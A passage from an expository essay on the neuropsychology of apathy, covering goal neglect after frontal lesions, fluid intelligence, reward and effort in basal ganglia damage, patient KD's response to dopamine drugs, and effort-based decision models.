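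Baddeley and Duncan report three further groups. Everyone also took the Culture Fair, which uses puzzles with geometric figures to measure fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

| Group | People | Failed to follow the sign in the first block | Correlation between failing and Culture Fair errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 29–47 | 90 | 15 (17%) | 0.38 |
| Adults aged 60–70 | 41 | 17 (41%) | 0.54 |
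| Adults aged 40–50, with a second task added | 38 | 8 (21%) | 0.56 |
| Patients with mainly frontal head injuries | 7 | 5 (71%) | Not reported |

Slowness in changing sides does not seem to explain the failures, because seven of the 15 people who failed in the first experiment began to follow the sign soon after the experimenter asked them to repeat the rule. Six never did, although nobody had told them outright that they were making mistakes. In the experiment with people in their sixties, the experimenter pointed out each error in the last block, and everyone who had been ignoring the sign then learned to use it. Goal neglect therefore responds to prompting, as auto-activation deficit does, but the prompt has to draw attention to the neglected rule, because these people were already busy with the rest of the task.

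The patient result is less secure. The group had only seven people, two of whom also had damage elsewhere in the brain. The experiment had no comparison group with damage only outside the frontal lobes, so it can't show that the frontal location of the injuries mattered. The 1996 paper nevertheless describes goal neglect as extremely common after frontal lesions, at least when a task is new, gives little feedback about errors and makes several demands at once.

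### Saying, following and caring

A person can state a goal, act on it or value it without doing all three. If someone asks the father at five to six what he is doing that evening and he answers that he is phoning his daughter, he can state the goal. He acts on it if he gets up at six to phone her without anyone asking. We might judge whether he values it by watching his face when he learns at midnight that he forgot. Luria's patient could state his goal of raising his hand but did not act on it, and nobody recorded whether he cared about it.

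Duncan's healthy volunteers might also have ignored the sign because they had no personal stake in it, and a reminder from the experimenter may have made it feel more important. Baddeley and Duncan's model does not clearly separate the two possibilities. In the model, the surroundings and the person's current purposes suggest several candidate goals, each goal is weighted by its importance, and the goal with the greatest weight controls behaviour. An instruction could fail to control behaviour because the person doesn't care about it, or because it has faded behind the other instructions.

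The experiment with the added task favours fading. The 38 volunteers had to press a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. Those who heard about the dots before the letter task missed an average of 3.2 early dots in the first block. Those who heard about them afterwards missed 6.6, and their misses correlated strongly with their Culture Fair errors (r = 0.64, against 0.12 in the other group). Hearing an instruction last could easily make it harder to keep active, but seems unlikely to make anyone care less about it. Baddeley and Duncan wanted the result replicated before relying on it, because each group had only about 19 people.

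### The IQ that survives frontal damage

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists attribute this to a common factor, general intelligence or *g*, and tests of fluid intelligence are among the best single measures of it. In the first experiment, people who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair, a fluid intelligence test, almost always neglected the sign. Nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average did, though few people scored at either extreme. In the older group, neglect was almost uncorrelated with vocabulary (r = 0.05), so it did not reflect poor verbal ability.

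Baddeley and Duncan explain the link by describing what a pattern puzzle requires. The missing piece might have to match in shape, length and shading, and nobody tells the person to check all three. He has to notice each requirement and keep applying it until he chooses, much as he has to keep following the plus sign while repeating letters. Duncan and colleagues went further in 1996 and suggested that *g* largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes.

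For decades, the obvious objection was that many frontal patients have normal or high IQs. Baddeley and Duncan replied that this depends on the test. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which clinics usually use, averages many subtests, some of which, such as vocabulary, draw on things a person learned long ago. With the neuropsychologist Paul Burgess, they tested three patients with major frontal damage and clear behavioural problems. The patients' IQs were 126, 130 and 128 on the Wechsler scale, but 87, 109 and 99 on the Culture Fair test. Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, concluded that the preserved IQs of such patients depend on how *g* is measured.

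Selection explains part of that gap, because people chosen for an unusually high score on one test tend to score closer to average on another. But this would usually account for several points, and the average gap was 30. The seven head-injured patients from the letter task provide a better test, because the researchers did not select them for high IQs and they matched them to healthy people in age, sex, social background and reading. Their Culture Fair scores were 11 points lower on average.

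Frontal damage does not always reduce fluid intelligence, and much seems to depend on where the damage lies. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues link the loss to particular parts of the frontal and parietal lobes (*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*). Neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together, so Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) used a mapping method designed to separate this tendency from the effect of each region (*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*). They found poor performance largely in patients with right frontal lesions, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*. The two groups disagree about the parietal lobes, but on either view a patient whose lesion misses the critical regions could keep his fluid intelligence. LD may be an example, since he planned poorly but reasoned normally.

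A patient whose cognitive inertia comes with a large fall in fluid intelligence is not a useful example for deciding whether a mind can be intelligent without having goals, because he has lost some of the intelligence that was supposed to survive. This is true even if he has a high Wechsler score on file.

### An errand in a London street

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, described three people with head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests for frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess then gave them everyday tasks to carry out.

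One test took place in a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. The patient had a list of errands, such as buying a brown loaf and gathering the information he needed to send a postcard, and rules to follow, such as spending as little as possible. In the other test, he had 15 minutes to divide among six easy tasks. He had to decide for himself when to switch between them, within rules about order and timing.

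All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay without a visible reminder. In the father's case, this would mean deciding at lunch to phone at six, becoming absorbed in a crossword and still working on it at seven.

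If that explanation is right, the patients kept their intelligence and their goal content, but their goals had less control over their behaviour than normal. That would make them more like Ruth than Paul. But the researchers measured intelligence with a Wechsler scale, so despite their good scores, the patients could still have lost fluid intelligence, like Burgess and Duncan's three patients.

It is also doubtful that these three people were apathetic. In these experiments, purposeful behaviour was misdirected rather than reduced. Someone who spends too long sorting one set of cards, or keeps repeating letters from the wrong side of a screen, is still active. A person who repeatedly loses track of his plans might do less at home, but nobody measured that here. This is one reason to share Dickson and Husain's doubts about cognitive apathy as a separate form.

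### How much fluid intelligence explains

If patients with frontal lobe damage plan badly only because their fluid intelligence has fallen, they should plan as well as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. Roca, Parr and colleagues tested this in 44 patients, 21 of whom took a second set of tests (*Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*). The patients averaged 91 on the Culture Fair, a test of fluid intelligence, and the healthy comparison group averaged 104, although the patients' estimated IQ before the damage was almost identical to the healthy group's. Roca and colleagues then adjusted the scores on the other tests for the difference in fluid intelligence.

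Instead of the Tower of London, they used the Hotel task, which was their nearest thing to a planning test. Tom Manly and colleagues had developed it from the 1991 test with six tasks. The person has 15 minutes to try five jobs from a hotel office, such as sorting coins and looking up telephone numbers. There isn't time to finish any of them, so the best strategy is to spend three minutes on each. The score is the total number of seconds by which the person's times differ from three minutes per job, so someone who never left the first job would score 1,440.

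| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Significant difference after adjusting for fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No (p = 0.36) |
| Words from a given letter (total over three letters) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No (p = 0.07) |
| Gambling task (good minus bad choices) | –1.2 | 13.8 | No (p = 0.29) |
| Hotel task (seconds from the ideal) | 585 | 319 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
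| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The card-sorting result is clear for the group, but it can't explain De Witte and colleagues' patient, who reasoned well yet failed the Wisconsin test. The result for word production is much less certain, since a p value of 0.07 doesn't rule out a real difference. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients still produced far fewer words than healthy people after the same kind of adjustment (p < 0.001). *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also rejects the idea that fluid intelligence can fully account for performance on such tests.

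The Hotel task result matters most for Shallice and Burgess's account. Scores on the task were only weakly related to fluid intelligence (r = 0.25), so even a large loss of fluid intelligence could explain only a small part of the patients' difficulty. Roca and colleagues averaged the unexplained part over five tests and linked it to damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) did not confirm that location in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*. They gave a shorter version of the task to 32 people with damage in various parts of the brain. The patients again divided their time badly, and the difference again remained significant after adjusting for fluid intelligence. But the worst performers had lesions scattered across both hemispheres, and even among the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, poor performance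 was not confined to those with damage at the front of the lobe.

Smith and colleagues also tried to isolate the difficulty of breaking away from an absorbing task. People judged either a picture or a word, and a slight change in the shape of a cue signalled when to switch between them. Healthy people were no slower to switch after 12 trials of the same task than after four, whereas patients were about two-thirds of a second slower. This fits the idea of a person getting stuck in what they are doing. Yet patients who were slow to switch were no more likely than others to divide their time badly on the Hotel task (r = –0.01). Smith and colleagues conclude that lifelike tasks need so many abilities that different patients fail them for different reasons. A failure to reactivate an intention may explain the difficulties of the three people in 1991, but a poor score on the Hotel task is not enough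 to diagnose it.

Manly and colleagues had tested more directly whether the intention was still there. As Smith and colleagues recount, patients did better on the Hotel task when they heard an occasional sound intended to break their focus and bring the overall goal back to mind. The sound carried no information about which job to do next or why it mattered, so the patients it helped must already have had the goal and cared about it enough to act once interrupted.

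## Whether rewards still reach action after basal ganglia damage

The prompts that rouse people with auto-activation deficit usually tell them what to do, unlike the sound in the Hotel task. A patient's response to such a prompt is therefore poor evidence of whether he had a goal of his own.

### Gain and value

A simple model shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a person acts whenever

g × V + P > 10

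where V is the value of the goal to that person, g is the gain (the share of the value that gets through to action), and P is the strength of any prompt. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

| Person | Gain (g) | Value (V) | Total with no prompt | Total with a prompt of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 12 | 12: acts | 21: acts |
| Lost gain | 0.2 | 12 | 2.4: does nothing | 11.4: acts |
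| Lost value | 1 | 2 | 2: does nothing | 11: acts |

Ruth has lost gain and Paul has lost value, but both sit still when left alone and act when prompted. Varying the strength of the prompt doesn't distinguish the two losses either. With Paul's V at 2, a prompt of 7.8 would rouse Ruth but not him, whereas if his V were 3, he would be easier to rouse than Ruth.

Offering a larger reward doesn't distinguish Ruth from Paul either. Doubling the goal's value to each of them would raise Ruth's total from 2.4 to 4.8 and Paul's from 2 to 4, and neither would get up. Because action depends on g multiplied by V, we can't tell from how much a person does whether g or V is low.

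*Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes a real case of this ambiguity. Researchers furnished a room with each participant's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, but patients with frontotemporal dementia still explored little of their own accord. The paper's possible explanations include a fault in valuing rewards and an inability to turn value into action, either of which would produce this behaviour.

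To tell lost gain from lost value, a researcher needs a measure of V that does not depend on g. One candidate is the body's reaction to a reward, such as sweating or widened pupils. Another is which of two equally easy-to-get things the person chooses when asked. A low g weakens the pull of both options but does not change their order, so Ruth should still choose what she has always liked.

### Squeezing a grip for money

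In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) developed a task that measures action and bodily reaction together. Healthy volunteers in a brain scanner saw a picture of a pound coin or a penny and then squeezed a hand grip. The harder they squeezed, the more of the coin they kept. Electrodes measured their skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats slightly.

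The volunteers squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies, and their skin responded more to pounds. The sight of a pound also raised activity in the ventral pallidum, the part of the globus pallidus that belongs to the emotional loop. Activity in the motor areas of the cortex followed the force of the squeeze instead. Pessiglione and colleagues concluded that the ventral pallidum has a role in incentive motivation. If so, a person with pallidal damage could still value money and be able to squeeze, but be unable to squeeze harder for a larger sum.

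Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested this in 13 patients with auto-activation deficit who had damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides. For comparison, they tested 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenter told participants how hard to squeeze. In the other, the amount of money participants could win depended on how hard they squeezed.

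The two groups adjusted their grip equally well to instructions, so the patients with auto-activation deficit had the strength and control to squeeze at different levels. Their skin responses to the money also did not differ from those of the Parkinson's patients, but only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more money was at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of possible rewards. In the model above, V is intact and g is close to zero. Levy and Dubois, who co-wrote the study, had proposed an account of the syndrome that predicts this result.

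One oddity is that patients who were indifferent to the stakes squeezed at all. A more detailed model, which Pessiglione (2021), in *Computational fingerprinting*, uses for tasks of this kind, explains how they could. Leaving out a term for fatigue and renaming the symbols, it gives the net value of a squeeze as

(1 + r × M) × F − c × F / (1 − F)

where F is force as a fraction of the person's maximum, M is the money at stake, r is sensitivity to reward and c is sensitivity to effort. The 1 stands for reasons to squeeze other than money, such as pleasing the experimenter. The net value is highest when

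F = 1 − √(c / (1 + r × M)).

With c = 0.25 and r = 1, the best force is 50% of maximum when no money is at stake and 75% when M is 3. If r falls to zero, the best force is 50% whatever the stake, because the person still wants to please the experimenter. If r is 1 but an unusual dislike of effort raises c to 0.49, the best force drops to 30% and 65%, so the person still responds to money. Patients whose force doesn't change with the stakes therefore probably have a problem with reward and not just an aversion to effort.

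However, r measures how much money affects force, so it does not distinguish Ruth from Paul. The effect could be small because the money means little to the person, or because the person values it but that value doesn't influence the movement. The claim that patients still value money therefore depends on the skin responses.

### How much the skin responses prove

Schmidt and colleagues found no difference in skin responses between two groups of 13, which is the evidence that the patients' responses were intact. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, at slightly more than one standard deviation. The study could therefore have missed moderately weaker responses in the patients.

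Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in the striatum and often causes apathy, so using Parkinson's patients as the comparison group shows that neither basal ganglia disease in general nor a dopamine shortage is enough to abolish the effect of money on force. But Parkinson's patients may not react normally to reward. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, the pupils of apathetic Parkinson's patients responded less to reward than those of other patients. If skin responses follow the same pattern, patients with auto-activation deficit could match a Parkinson's group and still react more weakly than healthy people.

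A third problem is that skin conductance responds to things that are exciting, alarming or just surprising, so Schmidt and colleagues had to assume that in their task it reflected an evaluation of the money. Even if it did, this may not be the evaluation that normally determines how hard people squeeze. In the 2007 experiment, some of the coins appeared for only 17 milliseconds, too briefly for the volunteers to see them. The volunteers still squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies, but their skin responses to the two did not differ measurably. Skin conductance may just be the less sensitive measure. It is also possible that the evaluations behind grip force and skin responses are partly separate, in which case a patient could lose the one that affects force and still have normal skin responses to money.

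Skin responses might also be a by-product of preparing to squeeze. Pessiglione and colleagues argued against this because, over the session, force declined for pennies while skin responses grew for pounds. But a later paper, *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy*, reports that more apathetic patients had weaker pupil responses to reward only when they were taking dopamine drugs and had to make a fast eye movement to get the reward. There was no such link when they had to keep still. A bodily reaction to reward seems to depend partly on whether the person is about to act, so it isn't a pure measure of how much they value the outcome.

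The earlier pupil study also found nearly the reverse of Schmidt and colleagues' result. The apathetic Parkinson's patients had weak pupil responses to money, yet they still moved their eyes faster for larger rewards when a target signalled when to move. However, the study could easily have missed a real weakness in their eye movements, because eye speed is a much less sensitive measure than pupil response. Raising the reward from nothing to 50 pence changed pupil responses by up to 59% but eye speed by only about 4%. The two studies together may therefore not show a true double dissociation, although they resemble one, with bodily evaluation intact and action unaffected by reward in Schmidt and colleagues' patients, and the opposite in the apathetic Parkinson's patients.

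Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that outcomes still matter to these patients. Schmidt and colleagues write that people with auto-activation deficit may react appropriately to good or bad news and then quickly return to a neutral state. We would expect the same of Ruth. They add that Laplane's first patient, who lay awake on his bed for hours, could play high-level bridge when someone got him started. His bridge playing is weaker evidence about what he valued, because the rules of a game set the player's goal.

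### Patient KD

Adam, Leff and colleagues studied one patient, KD, in more detail in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (2013). KD had been sociable until, at 41, strokes damaged the inner part of his globus pallidus on both sides, most severely in the region that connects with the orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He recovered physically within days, but he lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving to a new flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

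His IQ was in the normal range, and three neurologists found nothing wrong with his movement. He was not depressed on any of three rating scales. He scored 8 out of 12 on the parts of an apathy scale that cover initiative and interest, where scores above 4 are abnormal. He knew that he had changed but did not seem very concerned about it.

Nine months after the strokes, Adam and colleagues began testing KD with two eye-movement tasks. In one, the traffic lights task, a red light turned amber and then turned green after an unpredictable wait of about three-quarters of a second. KD had to look at a target as soon as the light turned green. An instant response earned 150 pence, and the reward fell by almost two-thirds with every tenth of a second of delay. Looking too early cost him 10 pence.

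People need about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, so anyone who waits for the green light moves too late to win the large rewards. A typical response to the light took 280 milliseconds and earned about 9 pence. To win more, a player has to guess when the light will change and commit to moving before it does. When healthy people guessed, they most often moved 63 milliseconds after the green light, which earned about 80 pence. About half of their guesses were too early, but guessing still earned much more than waiting.

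Healthy men of KD's age moved early in 42% of trials, and more often as the session went on. KD moved early in only 8%, and this did not increase. In the second task, a target appeared on the left or right and he had to look at it as fast as possible, with no guessing and no fines. Only one side paid at a time, and the paying side switched without warning every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people were 13 milliseconds faster to look at the side that paid, whereas KD was equally fast to both.

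### What dopamine drugs changed

Adam and colleagues then retested KD an hour after a single dose of levodopa. He now reached the rewarded side in 211 milliseconds and the other in 238. In the traffic lights task, his early movements rose from 14% in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last hundred. He then took levodopa every day for months, spent four weeks without medication, and finally took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

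| Person and treatment | Early eye movements | Average winnings per trial | Speed advantage for the rewarded side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD, untreated | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD, long-term levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD, four weeks without drugs | About as before treatment | 14p | Not significant |
| KD, ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

His daily life improved too, moderately on levodopa and markedly on ropinirole. He talked more spontaneously, took an interest in what was happening around him, got on better with people and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 to 4, which is in the normal range.

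Practice doesn't explain the changes in KD's performance on the tasks. Six healthy people who repeated the tasks an hour later without taking a drug performed no differently, and KD lost his preference for the rewarded side when he stopped levodopa. Levodopa also didn't simply make him faster, because his movements to the unrewarded side became slightly slower. The same dose had no significant effect on healthy volunteers in a double-blind test.

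The improvement in daily life is harder to attribute to the drugs. Adam and colleagues do not describe blinding for KD, so he and his doctors presumably knew what he was taking. They also give no apathy score for the four weeks without drugs. He may have recovered partly without the drugs' help, as people often do after a stroke, although the timing of the test results suggests that the drugs contributed.

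What the tasks measured is also uncertain. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that KD may have avoided early movements because he disliked risk, but this can't explain his results in the second task, which had no fines. He may also have been bad at guessing when the light would turn green, since nearly three-quarters of his few early movements came too soon. If his successful guesses were worth about 80 pence, as healthy people's typically were, guessing would have earned him little more than waiting. In the second task, he had to keep track of which side was paying. If he wanted the money but was slow to notice that the side had changed, he would still have looked at both sides equally fast.

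### Three explanations

Adam and colleagues attribute KD's apathy to insensitivity to reward, and connect it with a lack of motivation to obtain rewards. Schmidt and colleagues believe that patients like him still evaluate rewards, but that the evaluation fails to reach action. Their results do not conflict, because KD's tests measured only how reward affected his eye movements. The tests showed that g × V was low, but without a separate measure of V, "insensitivity" could mean either that the money did not matter to him or that its value did not influence his eye movements. Adam and colleagues themselves suggest that dopamine may have acted on systems that the strokes had left intact but disconnected.

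In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Habib places the problem earlier in the chain, in the emotional system. He cites Kent Berridge's work on animals' reactions to sweetness, which led Berridge to regard the ventral pallidum as the only distinct structure necessary for a normal positive reaction to a pleasant taste. If the human pallidum has the same role, damage there could make rewards less enjoyable, reducing their value as well as their effect on behaviour.

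But Habib also calls the condition a disconnection syndrome. He predicts that emotional expression stays flat even when prompting restores action, which is the clearest difference between his account and Schmidt and colleagues'. Schmidt and colleagues describe patients who react appropriately to news, which contradicts his prediction for at least some patients. Habib's thalamic and caudate cases, who showed little concern for their families, fit his model better. Both descriptions may be accurate, and the syndrome may include people who have lost different things.

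Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring both choices and bodily reactions in the same patients. The tests would need to avoid relying on the patient's ability to initiate action. For example, an experimenter could ask the patient to choose between two foods by pressing one of two buttons, and repeat each choice many times, as Yu and colleagues did with ventromedial patients. In a separate test, the patient would win or lose money without doing anything, and researchers would compare his bodily reactions with those of healthy people.

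| Explanation | Choices between foods | Reaction to winning without effort | Reaction to bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is intact but does not reach action | Consistent, and in line with earlier tastes | Normal | Normal |
| Rewards have lost their value | Close to random, or consistent but half-hearted | Weak | May be normal |
| Emotion in general has weakened | Close to random, or consistent but half-hearted | Weak | Weak |

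Near-random choices would be the most informative, because a patient who no longer minds what he eats has lost part of his goal content. Consistent choices would be less decisive, because a patient who valued everything at a sixth of what he used to would still choose chocolate over liquorice. Researchers would then need to know how strongly he reacted when he got the chocolate. If he chose consistently and reacted as strongly as a healthy person, but made no more effort for a large reward than for a small one, that would be very good evidence for lost gain.

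### What a quick reversal suggests

The speed of KD's response to levodopa makes it unlikely that the strokes had erased his goals. His preference for the rewarded side appeared within the first 40 trials after a single dose. He could not have relearned the value of money in that hour, so his brain must have kept whatever it needed to treat money as a reward. He later wanted ordinary things such as company and a job, and the drug is unlikely to have created those interests from nothing.

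That still doesn't show that he had wanted them all along. A man with flu may not want his favourite meal until the fever passes, even though he remembers that he likes it. Levodopa could have raised KD's g from 0.2 to 1 while V stayed at 12, or raised V from 2 to 12 while g stayed at 1, and his behaviour would have changed by about the same amount in either case.

Evidence about dopamine doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either. Pessiglione reports that dopamine drugs increase sensitivity to reward in Parkinson's disease, but that sensitivity is the parameter r, which combines gain and value. A scan suggested that the dopamine supply to KD's striatum was intact, so the drug didn't simply replace something he had lost. After treatment, his speed advantage for the rewarded side was two to three times that of healthy people. The extra dopamine seems to have compensated for the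 damage by strengthening the influence of reward beyond its usual level.

Adam and colleagues cite a study in which some people with Parkinson's disease became apathetic when they stopped their dopamine drugs after brain surgery, and ropinirole reversed the apathy. But levodopa did not help LD, the kitchen aide, even at 750 milligrams a day, more than twice KD's dose. Riveros and colleagues do not mention trying a drug like ropinirole, and LD's damage was more widespread than KD's, so his case does not show that dopamine drugs would fail in other people with pallidal strokes. LD later recovered his interests and much of his drive even though levodopa had not helped him, so a lack of response to levodopa is not evidence that a patient's goals are gone.

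Researchers could help settle the dispute by testing the choices as well as the speed of a patient like KD, with and without the drug. If he chose the same foods and music without the drug, and reacted to them just as strongly, the drug must have restored the link from value to action. If his choices became more definite and his enjoyment returned only when he took the drug, the foods and music had also lost some of their value to him.

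## Effort: when a goal is valued but not judged worth the work

A patient with disease of the brain's small blood vessels told her doctor that she used to read, sew and knit, but now mostly sat watching television. She said nothing was stopping her from reading, but "It's easier to watch a screen than read a book." When the doctor asked whether she would like to sew again, she answered that part of her wanted to say yes and part of her couldn't be bothered. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018) include the interview in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* as an example of marked apathy.

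She seems somewhat different from Ruth and Paul. She still enjoys the cinema when her daughter takes her, but she says a book takes more work than it is worth. If she is right, she has kept her goals and can still start things, but some rewards no longer seem worth the effort.

### Reward minus effort

Researchers express this balance as the subjective value of an option. One common formula is

SV = r × R − k × E²

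where R is the reward, E is the effort, r is how much reward counts for this person and k is how much effort counts. Squaring the effort makes hard work disproportionately costly. The person takes the option with the highest value, or does nothing if every value is below zero.

Suppose that a book offers 10 units of enjoyment for 3 units of effort, and television offers 6 for 1.

| | Book | Television | Choice |
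|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness (r = 1, k = 0.4) | 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 | 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 | Book |
| Effort counts double (r = 1, k = 0.8) | 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 | 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 | Television |
| Reward counts half (r = 0.5, k = 0.4) | 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 | Television |

Either change makes her switch on the television, although she would still pick the book if it were equally easy. The values in the last row are half those in the row above, so halving the weight of reward and doubling the weight of effort lead to the same choice for any pair of options. To tell the two changes apart, researchers must either measure separately how she reacts to rewards or assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. On that assumption, someone with a low r would choose less consistently, because her options would be closer in value.

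Experiments on rats show that an animal can become less willing to work for a larger reward while still preferring it. In one experiment, rats chose between a maze arm with a little food and an arm with more food behind a 30-centimetre barrier. Healthy rats usually climbed the barrier. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex took the easy food, but they chose the larger portion when both arms required the same effort. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* reports the same shift after loss of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in animals that could still climb when the barrier was the only way to food.

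### Apples for a squeeze

In the usual experiment with people, participants squeeze a grip for money. Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease*, showed participants a cartoon tree carrying between 1 and 15 apples, each worth a penny. A bar on the trunk showed how hard they would have to squeeze for one second to win the apples, from 10% to 80% of their own maximum. They could accept or refuse each offer. To refuse, they gave the other grip a small squeeze and waited as long as if they had accepted, so refusing saved effort but not time. Each person considered 180 offers, covering every combination of six rewards and six levels of effort.

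The study included 39 people with Parkinson's disease, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people of similar age. The patients attended two sessions, one on their usual dopamine drugs and one after going without them overnight, so the researchers could compare the effect of apathy with the effect of low dopamine.

| | Apathetic patients, compared with other patients | Patients off their drugs, compared with on them |
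|---|---|---|
| Fall in offers accepted | 10 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Offers most affected | Low reward, especially for little effort | High reward for high effort |
| Force after accepting | No significant difference | Lower, by 2.5% of maximum |

When patients with Parkinson's disease were taken off their dopamine drugs, they became less willing to work hard for large rewards, whether or not they were apathetic. This change differed from the pattern of choices associated with apathy, which is fairly good evidence that apathy and dopamine influence choices separately, though a study of 39 people could have missed a modest interaction between them. The apathetic group also had higher depression scores, but low mood itself was unrelated to how many offers patients accepted.

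Le Heron and colleagues conclude that reward attracts apathetic patients less than it attracts other patients, but that effort does not deter them more. The data support the point about effort well. Apathetic patients did not rate the squeezes as more demanding, and they accepted hard work about as readily as other patients when the reward was large enough.

The point about reward is less secure. In the statistical model, apathy did not significantly change the effect of reward on its own (p = 0.63), only the way that reward and effort combined (p = 0.004). A low r also doesn't explain the refusals well. The lightest squeeze takes almost no effort, so a person who turned it down because a penny meant too little to him should also turn down 15 pence for a very hard one. A fixed reluctance to act at all, however small the effort, would fit better. If that reluctance were equivalent to losing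 two pence, the one-penny offer would become a loss, while the 15-penny offer would keep most of its value. But the study doesn't establish this either, because the overall effect of apathy in the same model was not significant (p = 0.14).

### What the pupils add

A bodily reaction to money could show whether r has fallen. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (2016), Muhammed and colleagues measured the pupils and eye movements of 40 people with Parkinson's disease, 31 healthy people of the same age and 20 young adults. The task was much like Manohar and Husain's, with rewards of up to 50 pence for fast eye movements. The researchers adjusted the payments to each person's recent speed so that slow people would not earn less and become discouraged.

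The more apathetic the patients were, the less their pupil response differed between 50 pence and nothing. The correlation was –0.56 on dopamine drugs and –0.41 off them. Overnight heart recordings showed no sign that apathetic patients had a more general fault in the nerves that control such automatic reactions. The drugs strengthened the pupil response in both apathetic and other patients, so the effect of dopamine appeared separate from that of apathy, as in the grip experiment.

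These results favour a lower r, but when the apathetic patients were on medication, their pupils responded about as much as those of healthy people. Their response was weak only compared with that of the other patients, who reacted more strongly than healthy people for part of each trial. A person can therefore react normally to money and still be apathetic.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Amotivation associated with altered latent effort‐based decision‐making processes*, Morris, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave the apple task to 52 people with Parkinson's disease, 37 with Alzheimer's disease and 21 healthy people. They analysed choices and response times with the kind of model Yu and colleagues used, in which a preference builds up until it triggers a choice. In less motivated people, the preference built up more slowly and had to become stronger before it triggered a choice, and they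 were biased towards refusing. The bias resembles a fixed penalty for acting. However, motivation was related to almost every parameter in the model, including the time people needed to take in the offer and make the response, so the result doesn't identify one specific fault.

Other studies cast doubt on whether a weak response to reward is a distinguishing sign of apathy. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) tested 62 people with Parkinson's disease and found that those with depression also refused more offers, mainly because rewards attracted them less. *A Piece of the Neuroeconomic Puzzle*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which people with Parkinson's disease weighed effort and reward much as healthy people did.

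Squeezing a grip for small sums of money is also very different from deciding whether to see a friend. In *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, Kim, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 158 healthy people aged 60 to 90 to rate 26 everyday activities, such as watching television and going to the park. The 19 rating scales included enjoyment, physical effort and how hard the activity was to start. Participants then saw pairs of these activities and moved a slider towards the one they would choose in real life.

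The ratings fell into three groups, which Kim and colleagues labelled reward, effort and obligation. More apathetic people gave more weight to effort (p = 0.004), even after adjustment for impulsivity and depression, but they did not give significantly less weight to reward (p = 0.19). The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in apathy raised the weight of effort by about 15%.

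The two studies agree about physical effort, even though this finding looks like the opposite of the Parkinson's result. When Kim and colleagues examined the effort scales separately, apathy was associated with giving more weight to planning, mental effort and difficulty getting started, but not to physical effort. The apple task required almost no planning, and each new offer appeared automatically, so the task left out the kinds of effort that mattered most to Kim's apathetic participants.

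The same detail makes the study weak evidence on whether people with apathy judge the effort too great or have trouble starting. If a woman stays at home because going to the park is "hard to get started on", she is counting the difficulty of starting as part of the effort. The participants also only imagined their choices, and a person who says she would go to the park may not go.

### Stages instead of forms

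Masud Husain, Campbell Le Heron and their colleagues base a rival to Levy and Dubois's three forms of apathy on experiments like these. *The anatomy of apathy* (Le Heron, Apps and Husain, 2018) divides motivated behaviour into choosing whether to act, persisting, and learning from the outcome. Choosing can be divided further into thinking of something to do, deciding whether to do it, and beginning. That gives five stages, which cut across the three forms.

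| Stage | How the father might fail to phone his daughter | Nearest form in Levy and Dubois's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | The idea of phoning never occurs to him | Auto-activation deficit |
| Weighing them | He thinks of it, but it doesn't seem worth the trouble | Emotional-affective |
| Starting | He decides to phone and stays in his chair | Auto-activation deficit |
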